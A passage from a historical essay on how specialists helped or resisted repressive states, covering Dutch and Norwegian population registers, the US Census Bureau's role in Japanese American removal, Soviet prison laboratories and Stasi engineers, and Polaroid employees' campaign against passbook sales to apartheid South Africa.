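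Some Dutch people tried to destroy the files instead. On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine members of a resistance group, dressed as policemen, overpowered the guards at the Amsterdam population registry. The group forged identity cards and wanted to stop officials from checking them against the register. The raiders emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor, poured a flammable liquid over the papers and set off explosives.

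The attackers completely destroyed only 15 per cent of the data, according to the Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. But the registry could not use its archive for a long time, and civil servants in contact with the resistance took advantage of the mess to insert false records. Someone betrayed the group, and in July the Germans shot most of the attackers and their helpers. TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* names twelve dead.

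The attack helped people with forged papers more than it helped Jews still living at their registered addresses. The German deportation office already had its copy of Lentz's index, and large round-ups continued in Amsterdam from May to September 1943. The damage also depended on staff inside the registry, who could falsify records far more safely once the fire had disordered the files.

Some employees of Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague were secretly altering documents so that checks on forged identity cards would fail. They hid this well enough to deceive the Germans, but another part of the underground also knew nothing about it and pressed for an attack on the building. On 11 April 1944 six Mosquito bombers destroyed it and killed 59 employees, including some of the saboteurs. According to the Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers*, the loss of the files made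 it much easier to forge cards and look after people in hiding. But the raid came more than six months after the last round-ups in Amsterdam.

### Norway: a buried register and a helpful statistics bureau

Leif Konstad, who ran Norway's Central Passport Authority, helped hide its register of refugees from the Germans. He was an unlikely rescuer, since left-wing Norwegians despised him for keeping out socialists and communists who had fled from other countries. On 9 April 1940, the first day of the invasion, Jon Fjalestad, who directed the Labour Party's refugee office, asked him to help get rid of the register. Konstad handed it over immediately, and Fjalestad buried it near the village of Magnor. A few days later the German police came for the files. The Gestapo interrogated Konstad many times that month, but he never told them what had happened to the register.

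In *A dark chapter in the history of statistics?*, a critical speech to Nordic statisticians in 1998, Søbye says Konstad's decision saved many lives but gives no number. For Jewish refugees the protection was probably temporary, because in early 1942 the authorities made all Jews in Norway fill in a new form. Still, anyone on the buried register who was in danger had more time to leave the country or disappear.

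The Central Bureau of Statistics, by contrast, cooperated, although none of its staff belonged to Nasjonal Samling, the Norwegian Nazi party. On 29 January 1941 the party's own statistics office asked the Bureau how many Jews lived in each county and city. The Bureau answered the next day with a table from the 1930 census, which had counted 1,359 members of the Jewish community. Its director, Gunnar Jahn, joined a leading circle of the civil resistance that summer, and the occupiers imprisoned him in 1944.

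A refusal would have withheld very little information, although the speed of the reply looks bad. The Bureau had already published the figures, which contained no names and were out of date because Jewish refugees had arrived since 1933. The party's office never asked the Bureau about Jews again.

The Bureau's advice on population registers is harder to excuse. In February 1942 the head of the German uniformed police proposed a register in every municipality and said openly that he wanted to watch people's movements. Ninety-one towns and districts already had one, but about half the population lived in places that did not. To improve the system, the Bureau suggested that the registers cover births, deaths, marriages, divorces and adoptions as well as changes of address, and that cities report changes every two weeks. In November Jahn and a colleague sent the registrars instructions. The following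 May the Bureau asked the interior ministry when it would issue the full regulations.

The police made the mass arrests of October 1942 without help from the new registers. On 26 October, 300 policemen with 100 taxis went out to arrest Jewish men in Norway. Each patrol had a list of ten names and addresses taken from the forms that Jews had filled in that spring. Many of the men had moved since then, so the police looked up their new addresses in registers that the large cities had kept since before the war. On 26 November they arrested women, children and the elderly. The Germans deported 767 Jews from Norway during the war, and only 26 returned alive. The authorities used the new registers mainly to keep watch on people with one or two Jewish grandparents whom the police had not arrested.

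Søbye cannot rule out that the Bureau made its many detailed comments to delay the new registers, but no evidence from the time shows that anyone was stalling. Registration became so disordered that there are no figures for marriages in 1942, but this could equally be because inexperienced registrars were taking over records from parish pastors. The Bureau's letter of May 1943 asking for the regulations reads more like impatience than delay. Jahn did use his office against the regime in other ways. When the finance minister wanted to know the cost of the war damage so that Norway could bill Britain, Jahn agreed to calculate it because this let him collect economic data that were otherwise hard to get.

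A few other Norwegian officials did withhold information. The state police in Bergen wanted the tax returns of arrested Jews in order to seize their property. A local tax officer named Trætteberg refused, citing a section of the tax law and a ministry directive. The police arrested him but released him half an hour later, because someone else in his office had given them what they wanted. Staff at Ullevål Hospital in Oslo had more success. In December 1942 a policeman searched the hospital for Jewish patients, and staff on one ward delayed him for some time before letting him see its card file. He suspected that many Jewish women were on the ward, but he found no Jewish names in the file. Employees of the Oslo population register also said they had taken cards home to prevent their misuse, though it is unclear when they started or how many cards they took.

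### The bombing of the Oslo employment office

In 1944 Vidkun Quisling's collaborationist government in Norway planned to call up young Norwegians for labour service, which could also lead to service in the German forces. They were to report to the employment office at Akersgata 55 in Oslo on 19 May. On the evening of 18 May, Gunnar Sønsteby and Gregers Gram of the Norwegian resistance blew up the office while a third member, Max Manus, kept watch.

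A plaque on the site, recorded in the Historical Marker Database's *Oslogjengen*, credits the bombing with having "helped to stop" the call-up. The local society that put up the plaque makes a stronger claim elsewhere, that the attack made the mobilisation impossible. Neither text gives the number of people who would have reported or who later went into service. The society also writes that resistance to labour service became effective once Quisling stepped up his plans, so public opposition may have done much to stop the call-up. The bombing probably did disrupt the call-up planned for the next day, since the organisers had only hours to find another meeting place. The attackers in Amsterdam did not have this advantage of timing, because the Germans had already copied the information on Jews.

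### The US Census Bureau in 1942

The United States Census Bureau began helping the military within days of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, though it was under no pressure from an occupier. In 1942 the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and held them in camps, saying this was necessary to prevent espionage and sabotage. In 1988 Congress apologised and found that the policy had come largely from racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

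The Census Bureau had recorded race in the 1940 census. Two days after Pearl Harbor, it published the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the military on the West Coast tables for individual census tracts, which are small areas within a city or county. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. At the end of February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical experts, to San Francisco to help with the removal.

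Seltzer and Anderson call such small-area figures "mesodata". They contain no names but are detailed enough for use in the field. An army planner could use a county total to estimate how many people he would have to move, and a block map to decide which streets to send soldiers to and how many buses they would need. The law on census confidentiality mainly protected information about individuals, so the Bureau could hand over block counts without clearly breaking it. By 2001, Seltzer and Anderson write, there seemed to be general agreement that the Bureau had violated the spirit of its promises, if not the letter.

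The Bureau's director, J. C. Capt, went further. Before Congress had begun to consider the Second War Powers Act, which set aside the confidentiality rules, he indicated that he would let defence authorities check census information on individual Japanese Americans. The Bureau denied for decades that it had released any names, and in 2001 Seltzer and Anderson knew of no definitive evidence that it had. In 2007 they reported new archival evidence of one such release, which the Second War Powers Act had made legal. In August 1943 the Bureau gave the Treasury Department, which then ran the Secret Service, the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

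That release came a year after the removal and on the other side of the country, so it does not show that the army used names from the census on the West Coast. The army could manage without them because its posted orders required everyone of Japanese ancestry in a given area to report. If Capt had refused to supply the tract tables and maps, the planners would have had to rely on published totals and local knowledge. This might have slowed them, but there is little reason to think it would have stopped the removal.

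In early 1942 Capt and Dedrick strongly supported a national population register for military and statistical use, but the government never set one up.

### Why the experts helped

Seltzer and Anderson listed several possible reasons why statisticians helped: ideology, patriotism, obedience or fear, bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal. In the twentieth-century cases they studied, opportunism and zeal seemed to matter most. The officials they had in mind include Lentz, Jahn, Capt, Dedrick, Carmille and his rival Bunle, most of them respected specialists with long careers. Persecution gave them a chance to build the complete registers they had wanted anyway, or to make their offices more important. Seltzer and Anderson pointed to a similar finding about German medical scientists, some of whom taught racial hygiene without fully believing in it because they welcomed the chance to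 turn their research into policy.

Lentz fits this description well, since he made a better identity card than the Germans' own. Francis Walker, who ran the American censuses of 1870 and 1880 and was also commissioner of Indian affairs, does not fit it. Seltzer and Anderson think his racist beliefs influenced his decisions about counting Native Americans.

Their finding is a judgement about a few men, and they say the cases may not be representative. They chose cases in which someone had misused population data or tried to, so officials who quietly refused were unlikely to be included. A fair test of motives would compare the helpers with colleagues in similar posts who did not help. Motives are also hard to infer from official letters, as Carmille's offers of help to Vallat showed.

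Jahn's case shows how uncertain such judgements can be. Seltzer and Anderson, citing Søbye, count him among the statisticians who proposed major new collections of data under German influence. Jahn may have worked on the new registers out of professional zeal, but in Søbye's account the German police proposed them and Jahn's Bureau then commented on the plan.

If zeal matters more than ideology, an expert's politics are a poor guide to whether he will refuse. Jahn opposed the occupation but still advised on the registers, perhaps because he saw the task as a matter of good statistics. Konstad had little sympathy for many of the refugees in his files, yet he gave up the register as soon as Fjalestad asked. Konstad also had to decide only once, while Jahn's Bureau dealt with a long series of technical questions, each of which may have looked harmless.

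Seltzer and Anderson therefore recommend safeguards that do not depend on the character of whoever is in charge. The strongest is to avoid collecting the dangerous information, and soon after the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register. Seltzer and Anderson also think that professional codes of ethics could give staff a shared standard to unite behind when legal protections fail. In Bergen, Trætteberg had a written rule to cite, but the police still got the tax returns because a colleague did not follow it.

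## Secret police engineering in the Soviet Union and East Germany

The German occupiers of western Europe mostly relied on specialists whom other governments had trained and appointed, but the Soviet Union and East Germany had decades to organise their own specialists so that refusing was difficult or pointless. The Soviet security police imprisoned many of the engineers they wanted and made their living conditions depend on their work. East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) picked its engineers carefully and rewarded them. Few clear refusals are known in either system. The largest loss of technical skill came from East Germans who moved west, until their government closed the border in 1961.

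### The Soviet prison laboratories

Stalin's government accused engineers of sabotage before it put them to work as prisoners. For the Shakhty show trial of 1928, the secret police arrested 53 "bourgeois specialists" accused of "wrecking" industrial plants. The Bolsheviks distrusted such experts as holdovers from the old order. Twenty confessed, eleven received death sentences and five were shot, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's century of scientific autarky*. In May 1930 a secret order required officials to use convicted "wreckers" to repair the damage they had supposedly done. The convicts would get the books, materials and instruments they needed, but they had to work on police premises. These prison laboratories became known as sharashkas, from slang for a shoddy or bluffing outfit.

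The laboratories spread over the next two decades. In 1932 about nineteen specialists in plague and tularaemia, another bacterial disease, began work on biological weapons in a former convent at Suzdal. In 1938 Lavrenty Beria, a senior official in the security police who soon became its chief, set up a department for prison design bureaus. Most of the work was military until November 1949, when an order extended the system to many kinds of civilian research.

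Working in these laboratories spared prisoners much worse treatment. Lev Kopelev, a language specialist who spent years in them, described how interrogators first beat a man until he felt he was nothing, then gave him "a magnanimous ten years" in a sharashka. There the staff addressed him politely by name and fed him better than many people ate outside, and he worked in the warm and slept on a mattress with a sheet. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki*, which quotes this passage, adds that some scientists awaiting sentence in 1937 offered the police a list of weapons projects in return for being spared Siberia. Good work could also bring freedom. The Stalin Digital Archive holds a recommendation from Kliment Voroshilov and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, two of Stalin's closest colleagues, that the state release and commend a group of arrested engineers.

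The police also arrested people for their skills, according to the historian Asif Siddiqi's research on the sharashkas, which David-Fox (2016) summarises in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*. Officials believed that forced labour cost them almost nothing, which encouraged the secret police to target specialists in professions their camps could use. They "recruited" geologists for mining operations by arresting them. In most of the cases so far, a rare skill gave its owner some leverage because the authorities could not easily find a replacement. Under Stalin, such a skill could be a reason for arrest, and a prisoner who refused to work could not count on remaining the only expert the police had.

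### Secure telephones and voice identification at Marfino

In 1947 the security police walled off Marfino, a village on the edge of Moscow, and turned its former seminary into a laboratory. Imprisoned engineers, mathematicians and linguists worked there on a secure telephone for Stalin. The Russian journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan write in *The Red Web* that the ministry first asked Alexander Mints, a prominent physicist and radio engineer, to lead the project, but he declined. They give no reason and mention no punishment. His protégé Abram Trakhtman, an engineer and a major in state security, eagerly accepted a post at Marfino, and the project went ahead.

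A secure telephone scrambles speech so that an eavesdropper cannot understand it, then rebuilds it for the listener. Its designers therefore need to know which features of a sound make a word recognisable, whoever says it. Identifying a speaker requires finding features that vary between people but stay fairly constant in each person's speech. A laboratory with the equipment and linguists to develop secure telephones could also try to identify speakers by voice.

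The police gave Marfino this second task in late 1949. They had recorded a man telephoning the American embassy to offer military information and warn that a Soviet spy was about to leave for New York to get atomic secrets. Kopelev compared the recording with the voices of five suspects and picked out an official of the Foreign Ministry, whom the police arrested. The future writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, then a prisoner working as a mathematician, contributed a good deal to the method. Kopelev believed he had founded a new science and named it phonoscopy.

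The result did not entirely satisfy Kopelev, though the officers had no doubts about it. Choosing the best match among five voices can identify the caller only if he is one of the five, and the method was so new that nobody knew how often it picked the wrong man. If Kopelev had refused to help, the police might still have caught the official, because they already had a short list and could have interrogated everyone on it.

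### Kopelev's loyalty and Solzhenitsyn's transfer

Kopelev could have done this job badly more easily than almost anyone else in these cases, because he was inventing the method and few people could have checked his answer. But he wanted to succeed. Leonard Schapiro, reviewing the memoir *Ease My Sorrows* for The New York Review of Books in 1983, found no sign that identifying the caller had troubled his conscience. Schapiro suggested that the call was so obviously treasonable that it helped silence any doubts about the identification.

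Kopelev was also still a convinced communist. By the time he reached Marfino, he had spent three years in camps and prisons, as Marion Dönhoff recalled in her *Laudatio* for him (1981). He knew that the system was unjust to him and the men around him, but he thought the revolution had been right. The killing of Lenin's old comrades horrified him, yet he explained it as something all revolutions do, as when Cromwell had the Levellers shot. Kopelev published this account after becoming a dissident, when he could easily have claimed that he had secretly held back, which makes his admission that he helped willingly more credible. His case also suggests that imprisonment does not always turn a specialist against the work, particularly when he finds the problem interesting and believes in the cause.

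Solzhenitsyn worked at Marfino from 1947 to 1950, according to the Solzhenitsyn Center's *1942-53*, and then the police sent him to a labour camp at Ekibastuz in Kazakhstan. He left with another prisoner, Dmitri Panin. Scammell, in *Quite Siberia*, judges that Solzhenitsyn's nearly three years in the laboratory probably saved his life.

In Solzhenitsyn's novel *In the First Circle*, a mathematician named Gleb Nerzhin turns down a transfer to code work and is sent to the camps. Nerzhin closely resembles Solzhenitsyn, so many readers assume that Solzhenitsyn left Marfino for the same reason. A novel is weak evidence for that, and he could also have been sent away because of a quarrel with a superior or a change of plan. Still, the prisoners at Marfino all knew that the police could send them back to a camp at any time. Kopelev and others continued the voice research after Solzhenitsyn's removal.

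Only one refusal at Marfino coincided with the end of a project, and it came from Trakhtman, who was not a prisoner. After the success with the telephone call, a general gave him permission to set up an institute for speech recognition and speaker identification. Officials then repeatedly raised difficulties about the building. Stalin's campaign against Jews had reached the security police by January 1950, and Trakhtman was Jewish. When he learned that he would get no imprisoned engineers, he refused to direct the institute without them. The general cancelled the institute, and Trakhtman lost his rank and his place at Marfino.

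Trakhtman was bargaining, and the officials' hostility would probably have got the institute cancelled anyway. The police also kept the people who could do the research. In December 1953 they moved eighteen prisoners from Marfino to Kuchino, outside Moscow, and Kopelev followed a month later. The Soviet security police became the KGB in 1954, and Kuchino became its main research centre for surveillance technology. The cancellation may have delayed work on speech, but the KGB still combined that work with telephone tapping.

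### Did the prisoners slow their work?

Elsewhere in the camp system, overreporting output was so common that prisoners had a word for it, *tukhta*. A work gang would report more timber than it had felled, and its overseers often accepted the figure because they had targets to meet too. *Tukhta* (Welsh, 2024) treats the practice as a form of resistance to a regime that ruled through audits. Imprisoned scientists could have done something similar by reporting tests they had not run or difficulties that did not exist.

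The prisoners at Marfino had less room to stall than Carmille had. Free engineers worked alongside them, so the police had other specialists who could judge whether a delay was reasonable. Prisoners also had strong reasons to produce results, since success might bring release and failure might get them sent east. But a prisoner who expected to go to a camp when his project ended had a motive to prolong it. In the records, a delay meant to protect himself would look the same as one meant as resistance.

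Police accusations are almost useless as evidence that imprisoned engineers deliberately held back their work. The security police had been charging engineers with wrecking since the 1920s, and they obtained confessions by force. The Soviet state made up cases of sabotage, while in France the danger is that admirers exaggerate it after the war. Better evidence would be a prison laboratory that fell far behind a free one with similar equipment, or letters and diaries in which prisoners discussed holding back, although few would have risked writing them.

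The laboratories produced useful work. Lateral Magazine cites a report in which the security police listed twenty completed weapons projects by prisoners, twelve of which went into mass production. The police were advertising their own achievements and probably had little reason to list failures, so the report doesn't show how often projects succeeded. But some of the products are beyond dispute. Factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2 bombers, which Vladimir Petlyakov had designed as a prisoner. Leon Theremin, who invented the electronic instrument named after him, built a listening device that the Soviets hid in a gift to the American ambassador. It transmitted from the ambassador's residence for years.

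The voice research also continued for decades. *Sound on the Quiet* (2023) describes a police department for "fonoscopy" that opened in Prague in 1975 to identify speakers, and openDemocracy traces a present-day Russian speech-recognition company, the Speech Technology Center, back to Marfino. If prisoners did work slowly, the police still got much of what they wanted. Free engineers might have produced more, but that difference would be an effect of imprisonment and not necessarily of resistance.

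### The Stasi's engineers and files

The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff by 1989, in a country of some 16 million people. Its operational-technical sector, the OTS, developed and supplied equipment for officers who tapped telephones, opened letters and followed people. The Crypto Museum's list of such equipment includes a Geiger counter for tracking people and objects marked with a radioactive substance. It also includes Soviet bug detectors and direction finders, and a Polish cipher machine. The Stasi could therefore get some equipment from allied states if its own engineers failed to produce it.

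The Stasi generally distrusted people who volunteered. Its officers chose candidates themselves, often from families already in the service, and checked their politics, relatives and contacts in the West before approaching them. Recruits signed a pledge, held military ranks and accepted military discipline and supervision of their private lives. They usually earned more than they would have in a civilian job. The Stasi was therefore unlikely to approach an engineer with doubts, and if it did and he refused, his refusal would have left at most a note in a recruitment file.

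This may be why there is no well-known case of an OTS engineer refusing to build a device. The best-known defector among technically trained officers, the physicist Werner Stiller, worked in another part of the Stasi, the Sector for Science and Technology, which stole Western research. In January 1979 he fled to West Berlin with secret documents, and his information led to the arrest of East German agents in the West. His defection damaged espionage abroad much more than surveillance at home. Two years later the state executed Werner Teske, an economist in the same sector, for a similar escape he had planned but never attempted.

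Slow-walking inside the OTS would be hard to detect, but some records might show it. In 1987 and 1989 the office of Wolfgang Schwanitz, a deputy minister, compiled a file on how well the sector was meeting other departments' demands in quantity and quality. Archivportal-D's *Potential der Abteilung OTS* lists surveys of the sector's workshops and staff deployment among the file's contents. Unexplained shortfalls there would resemble the missed quotas that Scott advised historians to look for. Historians would still need to check whether they came from shortages of parts and machines, which were common throughout the East German economy.

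The Stasi also had its own programmers. By the 1980s they had built a central database of persons and a system called SIRA, which logged information that spies sent from abroad. But officers still depended heavily on paper. BStU's *About the Archives* describes finding aids including card indexes known as F 16 and F 22. The surviving Stasi records fill 111 kilometres of shelves.

To find a file on someone, a clerk looked up the name in F 16 to get a registration number, then used that number in F 22 to find the type of case, its code name and the department in charge. The F 16 card did not show whether its subject was a target or an informer, and the F 22 card did not give the subject's real name. This separation hid informers' identities from most of the Stasi's own staff. Programmers who refused to work on the Stasi's databases could have made searches slower, but clerks could still have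 used the cards.

### Emigration before the Berlin Wall

Before 1961, an East German engineer who disliked his government could take a train to East Berlin and cross into the western half of the city. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and August 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Refugee Movement (1950–1963)*. Around 330,000 of them left in 1953, the year of a workers' uprising. Country Studies puts the total at nearly 3.5 million. This higher figure appears to include people who left the Soviet zone before East Germany was founded in 1949, since Time's *East Germany: The Tramp of Migrants* (1961) gives 3.4 million since the end of the war.

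The loss of skilled workers alarmed the East German government more than their share of the total might suggest. Time's *Berlin* reported that more than 16,000 trained engineers had left since 1954, along with 912 university teachers and 16,500 schoolteachers. Over six years the country also lost 5,107 doctors, dentists and vets. At one hydraulic-equipment plant in Saxony, seventeen leading engineers left together and took all the blueprints, which their replacements could have used to learn the work.

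Most of these people left for better pay, to join relatives, to escape political pressure or for several such reasons, rather than to refuse to take part in repression. Chapter 3 of Patrick Major's *Behind the Berlin Wall* places *Republikflucht*, the regime's term for flight from the republic, "between defection and migration". The government tried to keep sought-after doctors, scientists and engineers with individual contracts that offered higher salaries and other privileges. The departures continued, and in the first three months of 1961 the number of asylum seekers was 40 per cent higher than a year earlier.

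The Politburo, the ruling party's leadership, then ordered the border with West Berlin closed. In the early hours of Sunday 13 August 1961, during the summer holidays, police and workers' militias guarded the line while crews tore up the connecting roads and put up barriers. *Construction of the Berlin Wall* describes how East Berlin building workers replaced the barbed wire with concrete over the following days and weeks while border guards watched them closely. Later in the 1960s, emigration fell to under 20,000 a year. Most of those allowed to leave were old enough to retire, so the state lost little labour by letting them go.

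Emigration thus did enough damage to force the government to change its policy. No refusal at Marfino or in the OTS is known to have done that. East Germany was still short of skilled workers after the border closed, and Time's *East Germany: Intolerable Conditions* reported that it brought in 55 doctors from allied countries for three-year terms. But most of the people who left had worked in factories, hospitals, schools and farms, and there is little evidence that their departure weakened the secret police. The state's response made repression worse for everyone who remained. At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall, and the Stasi grew to several times its 1961 size.

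### How the two states countered non-cooperation

Between them, the two governments used five main measures to keep specialists working, each better suited to countering some forms of non-cooperation than others.

| Measure | What it mainly prevented | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imprisonment | Open refusal and exit | Prisoners could still hold back effort and ideas |
| Privilege | Exit and slow-walking | It failed when people had better offers abroad |
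| Selection | Open refusal | Screening missed people who hid their doubts or changed their minds |
| Splitting up tasks | Leaks, and objections from people who understood the whole project | Honest staff also lacked information they needed |
| Blocking exit | Emigration | It did not bring back those who had left, or make others work well |

Imprisonment and privilege were most effective at getting scientists to work when combined. A warm room and a decent meal would not have persuaded a free scientist to work for the security police, but they mattered a great deal to a prisoner who could be sent to fell trees in Siberia instead. East Germany had no such threat while the border was open, so it had to compete with West German salaries.

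Neither measure prevents leaks, and the Soviet authorities tightly controlled copying. In the early 1950s the physicist Vladimir Fridkin built the country's first photocopier, and the responsible minister ordered it into mass production. Fridkin's colleagues later used his machine to copy articles from foreign journals. In 1957 a KGB employee told him she had to destroy it because visitors could copy prohibited material. Soldatov and Borogan write that institutes later kept imported photocopiers locked up and had a special employee operate them under KGB supervision. The KGB kept type samples from typewriters so that it could trace a document to the machine that typed it. These controls made leaking more dangerous, but they deprived loyal scientists of a useful tool.

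Stopping people from leaving was the most drastic measure, because East Germany could not confine its engineers without confining almost everyone else. Russia did not close its borders in this way when many programmers left in 2022. The Wall also kept dissatisfied workers in the factories. In one quarter after the border closed, East German industry lost more than 850,000 working days to absenteeism, which Time attributed partly to passive resistance. Some of the absent workers were no doubt ill or queuing for food. A government that stops people from leaving will have more trouble telling such absences from deliberate ones, and it will still need the workers' cooperation.

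## Polaroid workers and South Africa's passbooks, 1970 to 1977

Engineers who openly defied the security police in Moscow or East Berlin risked prison, while in the United States the usual risk was dismissal. In October 1970 two employees of the camera company Polaroid began a public campaign against its sales to South Africa, and within five months both had lost their jobs. Polaroid stopped selling directly to the country in 1977, but only after a former employee of its South African distributor passed on a copy of a delivery note, though admirers often credit the campaign. The South African government kept using passbooks, the identity documents the campaigners objected to, until 1986.

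### The pass laws and the ID-2

Apartheid, the system of racial separation that South Africa's white government built up from 1948, depended on controlling where Black people lived and worked. A 1952 law replaced the older passes with a single "reference book", usually called a passbook. Every Black South African over sixteen had to carry one at all times and show it to any policeman who asked. It contained the holder's photograph, address and tax record, and the holder's employer had to sign it every month. Thompson explains in *The Labour of Solidarity* that without this signature the holder could not stay longer than 72 hours in a "white" area, which meant most of the country. In 1960 police at Sharpeville shot dead 69 people during a protest against these laws. Thompson cites a 1971 New York Times report that about half of South Africa's prisoners, some 44,000 people, were in jail for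 pass offences.

Polaroid began selling its ID-2 identification system in late 1966. One camera photographed the person and another their written details. After 45 seconds an operator could join the two pictures and seal them in plastic, which made the card hard to alter. *Polaroid in Südafrika* (Jelonnek, 2019) reports that the company advertised a speed of up to 200 cards an hour. Most of the customers it lists had nothing to do with repression. They included hundreds of American colleges and several states, which used the system for driving licences.

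The ID-2 also had a button that brightened the flash. The artist Adam Broomberg believes Polaroid designed it for photographing Black South Africans, because it increased the flash by 42 per cent and, he says, black skin absorbs 42 per cent more light. Polaroidland's *Polaroid and Apartheid* (2013) replies that Polaroid designed its cameras mainly for Americans and hardly thought about Africa. Broomberg's figures could explain the button's use, but they are poor evidence of why Polaroid added it.

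### The card on the bulletin board

Caroline Hunter was a chemist in Polaroid's colour film laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ken Williams was a company photographer. In 1970 they noticed an identity card on a bulletin board at work, with a colleague's face, an African name, and words linking the holder to mines and to South Africa. Neither had known that Polaroid did business there. Hunter said in a 2023 lecture, quoted in Boston Art Review, that she still did not know what the card was for or how it had got there. The card prompted them to do some library research, and they concluded that the South African government was using Polaroid products to make passbooks.

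On 5 October Hunter and Williams began handing out leaflets to other employees. Three days later more than 200 people, most of them Polaroid staff, attended a rally outside the headquarters. Hunter and Williams's group, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1970), demanded that the company leave South Africa completely, state its position on apartheid publicly in the United States and South Africa, and give its South African profits to African liberation movements. Polaroid refused, and on 27 October the group called for a worldwide boycott.

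Like the Google employees who campaigned against a military contract in 2018, the Polaroid workers objected to how others would use their work. "We demand that we no longer be used as tools to enslave our brothers," they wrote. But they did not withhold that work. Hunter stayed in her laboratory until the company suspended her, and no engineer is known to have refused to work on the ID-2. The campaign instead asked customers to stop buying Polaroid cameras. It relied on publicity, to which the company was unusually vulnerable because of its reputation as a liberal employer.

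The movement was small. In mid-November, The Harvard Crimson's *Workers Picket Polaroid Dealer* (1970) reported six members and sympathisers picketing outside a Boston department store. Boston Art Review mentions a Black man who worked at Polaroid from 1961 into the 1980s and later told an interviewer that he had never heard of the movement.

### Advertisements, an "experiment" and dismissals

Polaroid made its first concession two weeks after the rally, when it announced that it would stop selling any product, including film, that might be used directly or indirectly in the passbook programme (The Harvard Crimson, *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa*, 1970). In newspaper advertisements on 25 November, it condemned apartheid, asked whether it should stop doing business in South Africa, and answered, "We don't know." A committee of fourteen Black and white employees studied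 the question, and four of them spent ten days in the country.

One of the four, a Black employee named Chuck Jones, told a Johannesburg newspaper that they could recommend an immediate end to sales. But he also reported an argument for continuing them. If Polaroid pulled out, the government could find another dealer with a slower camera. It might still issue as many passbooks, and Black applicants would spend longer standing in the sun to get them.

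In January 1971 Polaroid announced in a second advertisement that it would stay in South Africa for at least a year as an "experiment". Its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, would end all sales to the government, raise the pay of its non-white staff substantially and train them for important jobs. Polaroid would also help pay for the education of about 500 Black students.

The company said that Black South Africans supported this plan. Margaret Marshall, a former president of South Africa's national students' union, pointed out in a letter to The Boston Globe that calling for economic withdrawal was a crime there, punishable by at least five years in prison and possibly by death. Black South Africans who wanted Polaroid to leave would therefore have put themselves in danger by telling its visitors. The African National Congress (ANC), a liberation movement that could speak freely because it was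 in exile, had already cabled its support for Hunter and Williams's demands.

Law and politics also limited how far African employees could be promoted at Frank & Hirsch. The most senior were supervisors with no authority over white staff, and the government had said it would not allow white workers to serve under Black ones. Pay was easier to change. At the start of the experiment, 37 of the firm's 155 African employees earned slightly less than Johannesburg's official estimate of what a Soweto family needed for bare subsistence in 1969. Jelonnek finds that some wages and working conditions improved.

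Williams left in October 1970. He said managers had threatened his job, while Polaroid said he had resigned. On 3 February 1971 he and Hunter testified against the company before a United Nations committee. Six days later Polaroid told all staff that publicly supporting a boycott of its products was misconduct that could lead to dismissal. The next day it suspended Hunter without pay, and soon afterwards dismissed her. Jelonnek writes that the movement's activity then gradually died down.

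Polaroid resisted for so long partly because Edwin Land, its founder, who still ran the company, feared that giving in to what he called a movement of "two or three people" would only bring new demands. He also believed that other American companies were watching. The company had little money at stake in South Africa, which accounted for less than half of one per cent of its sales. Thompson puts its profits there at about $300,000 a year.

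### What Polaroid had sold

The evidence is weak for the campaigners' claim that the ID-2 was used to produce passbooks. In a memo of 6 October 1970, Polaroid admitted that its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, had bought about 65 of the systems since 1967. It said that Frank & Hirsch had resold them to industrial firms for staff cards and to the army and air force to identify their own personnel. Polaroid had turned down orders from the Bantu Administration, the department responsible for passbooks.

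Ten Polaroid employees defended the company in the magazine *Physics Today* in April 1971. Four signed their names, including the researcher Stephen Benton, and six remained anonymous. They said that 52 of the systems had gone to private firms and 13 to the military, and that nobody had ever taken a passbook photograph with an ID-2. So some of Polaroid's technical staff were willing to oppose Hunter publicly.

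Even ten systems could have photographed some four million people in a working year, since each could make 1,600 cards in an eight-hour day at the advertised speed. Who owned the systems and how the owners used them therefore matters more than how many there were. Jelonnek looked for a passbook in the ID-2's format or with its type of lamination and did not find one. He concludes that the sales are certain but that large-scale use for passbooks is unproven, and that only South African archives are likely to show whether some mines or regions tried the system.

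The evidence about film is stronger. The same ten employees said that about 10 per cent of passbook photographs were on Polaroid film, taken with ordinary Polaroid cameras or with identification cameras from other American companies. The Harvard Crimson's *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid* gave the share for 1970 as 20 per cent, attributing the figure to Polaroid's own statistics. Both numbers therefore come from the company or its defenders and are hard to check. Hunter replied in September that "all passbooks are produced on instant film", but did not name Polaroid or the ID-2. *Polaroid and South Africa* (Hunter, Benton and colleagues, 1971) thus left the question open.

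Even the memo of October 1970 conceded that photographs for identity documents were being taken on all kinds of film, including Polaroid's Types 42 and 47 from commercial sources, and that other manufacturers' cameras at the Bantu Administration used standard Polaroid film. The company could therefore truthfully deny that it had sold the government a passbook machine, even though the government used its film to make passbooks. Thomas Wyman, a Polaroid vice-president, acknowledged in testimony to Congress in 1971 that customers could get the film indirectly even if the company stopped selling it to the government.

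Williams exaggerated his case when he told the same congressional hearings that the ID-2 would bring Americans "their first days of slavery". Jelonnek thinks such claims probably damaged the movement's credibility.

### The leaked delivery note

Indrus Naidoo, a former employee of Frank & Hirsch, provided the proof that the movement had lacked. In October 1975 he had someone send a photocopy of one of the firm's delivery notes to the United States. The magazine Southern Africa printed the note and reported that it was for a delivery of Polaroid film on 22 September to the Bantu Reference Bureau in Pretoria, which administered the passbooks. The top line was for 2,000 films. One of the two types listed was Type 42, which the company's memo had mentioned five years earlier. The copy was unsigned because someone had made it before the film went out.

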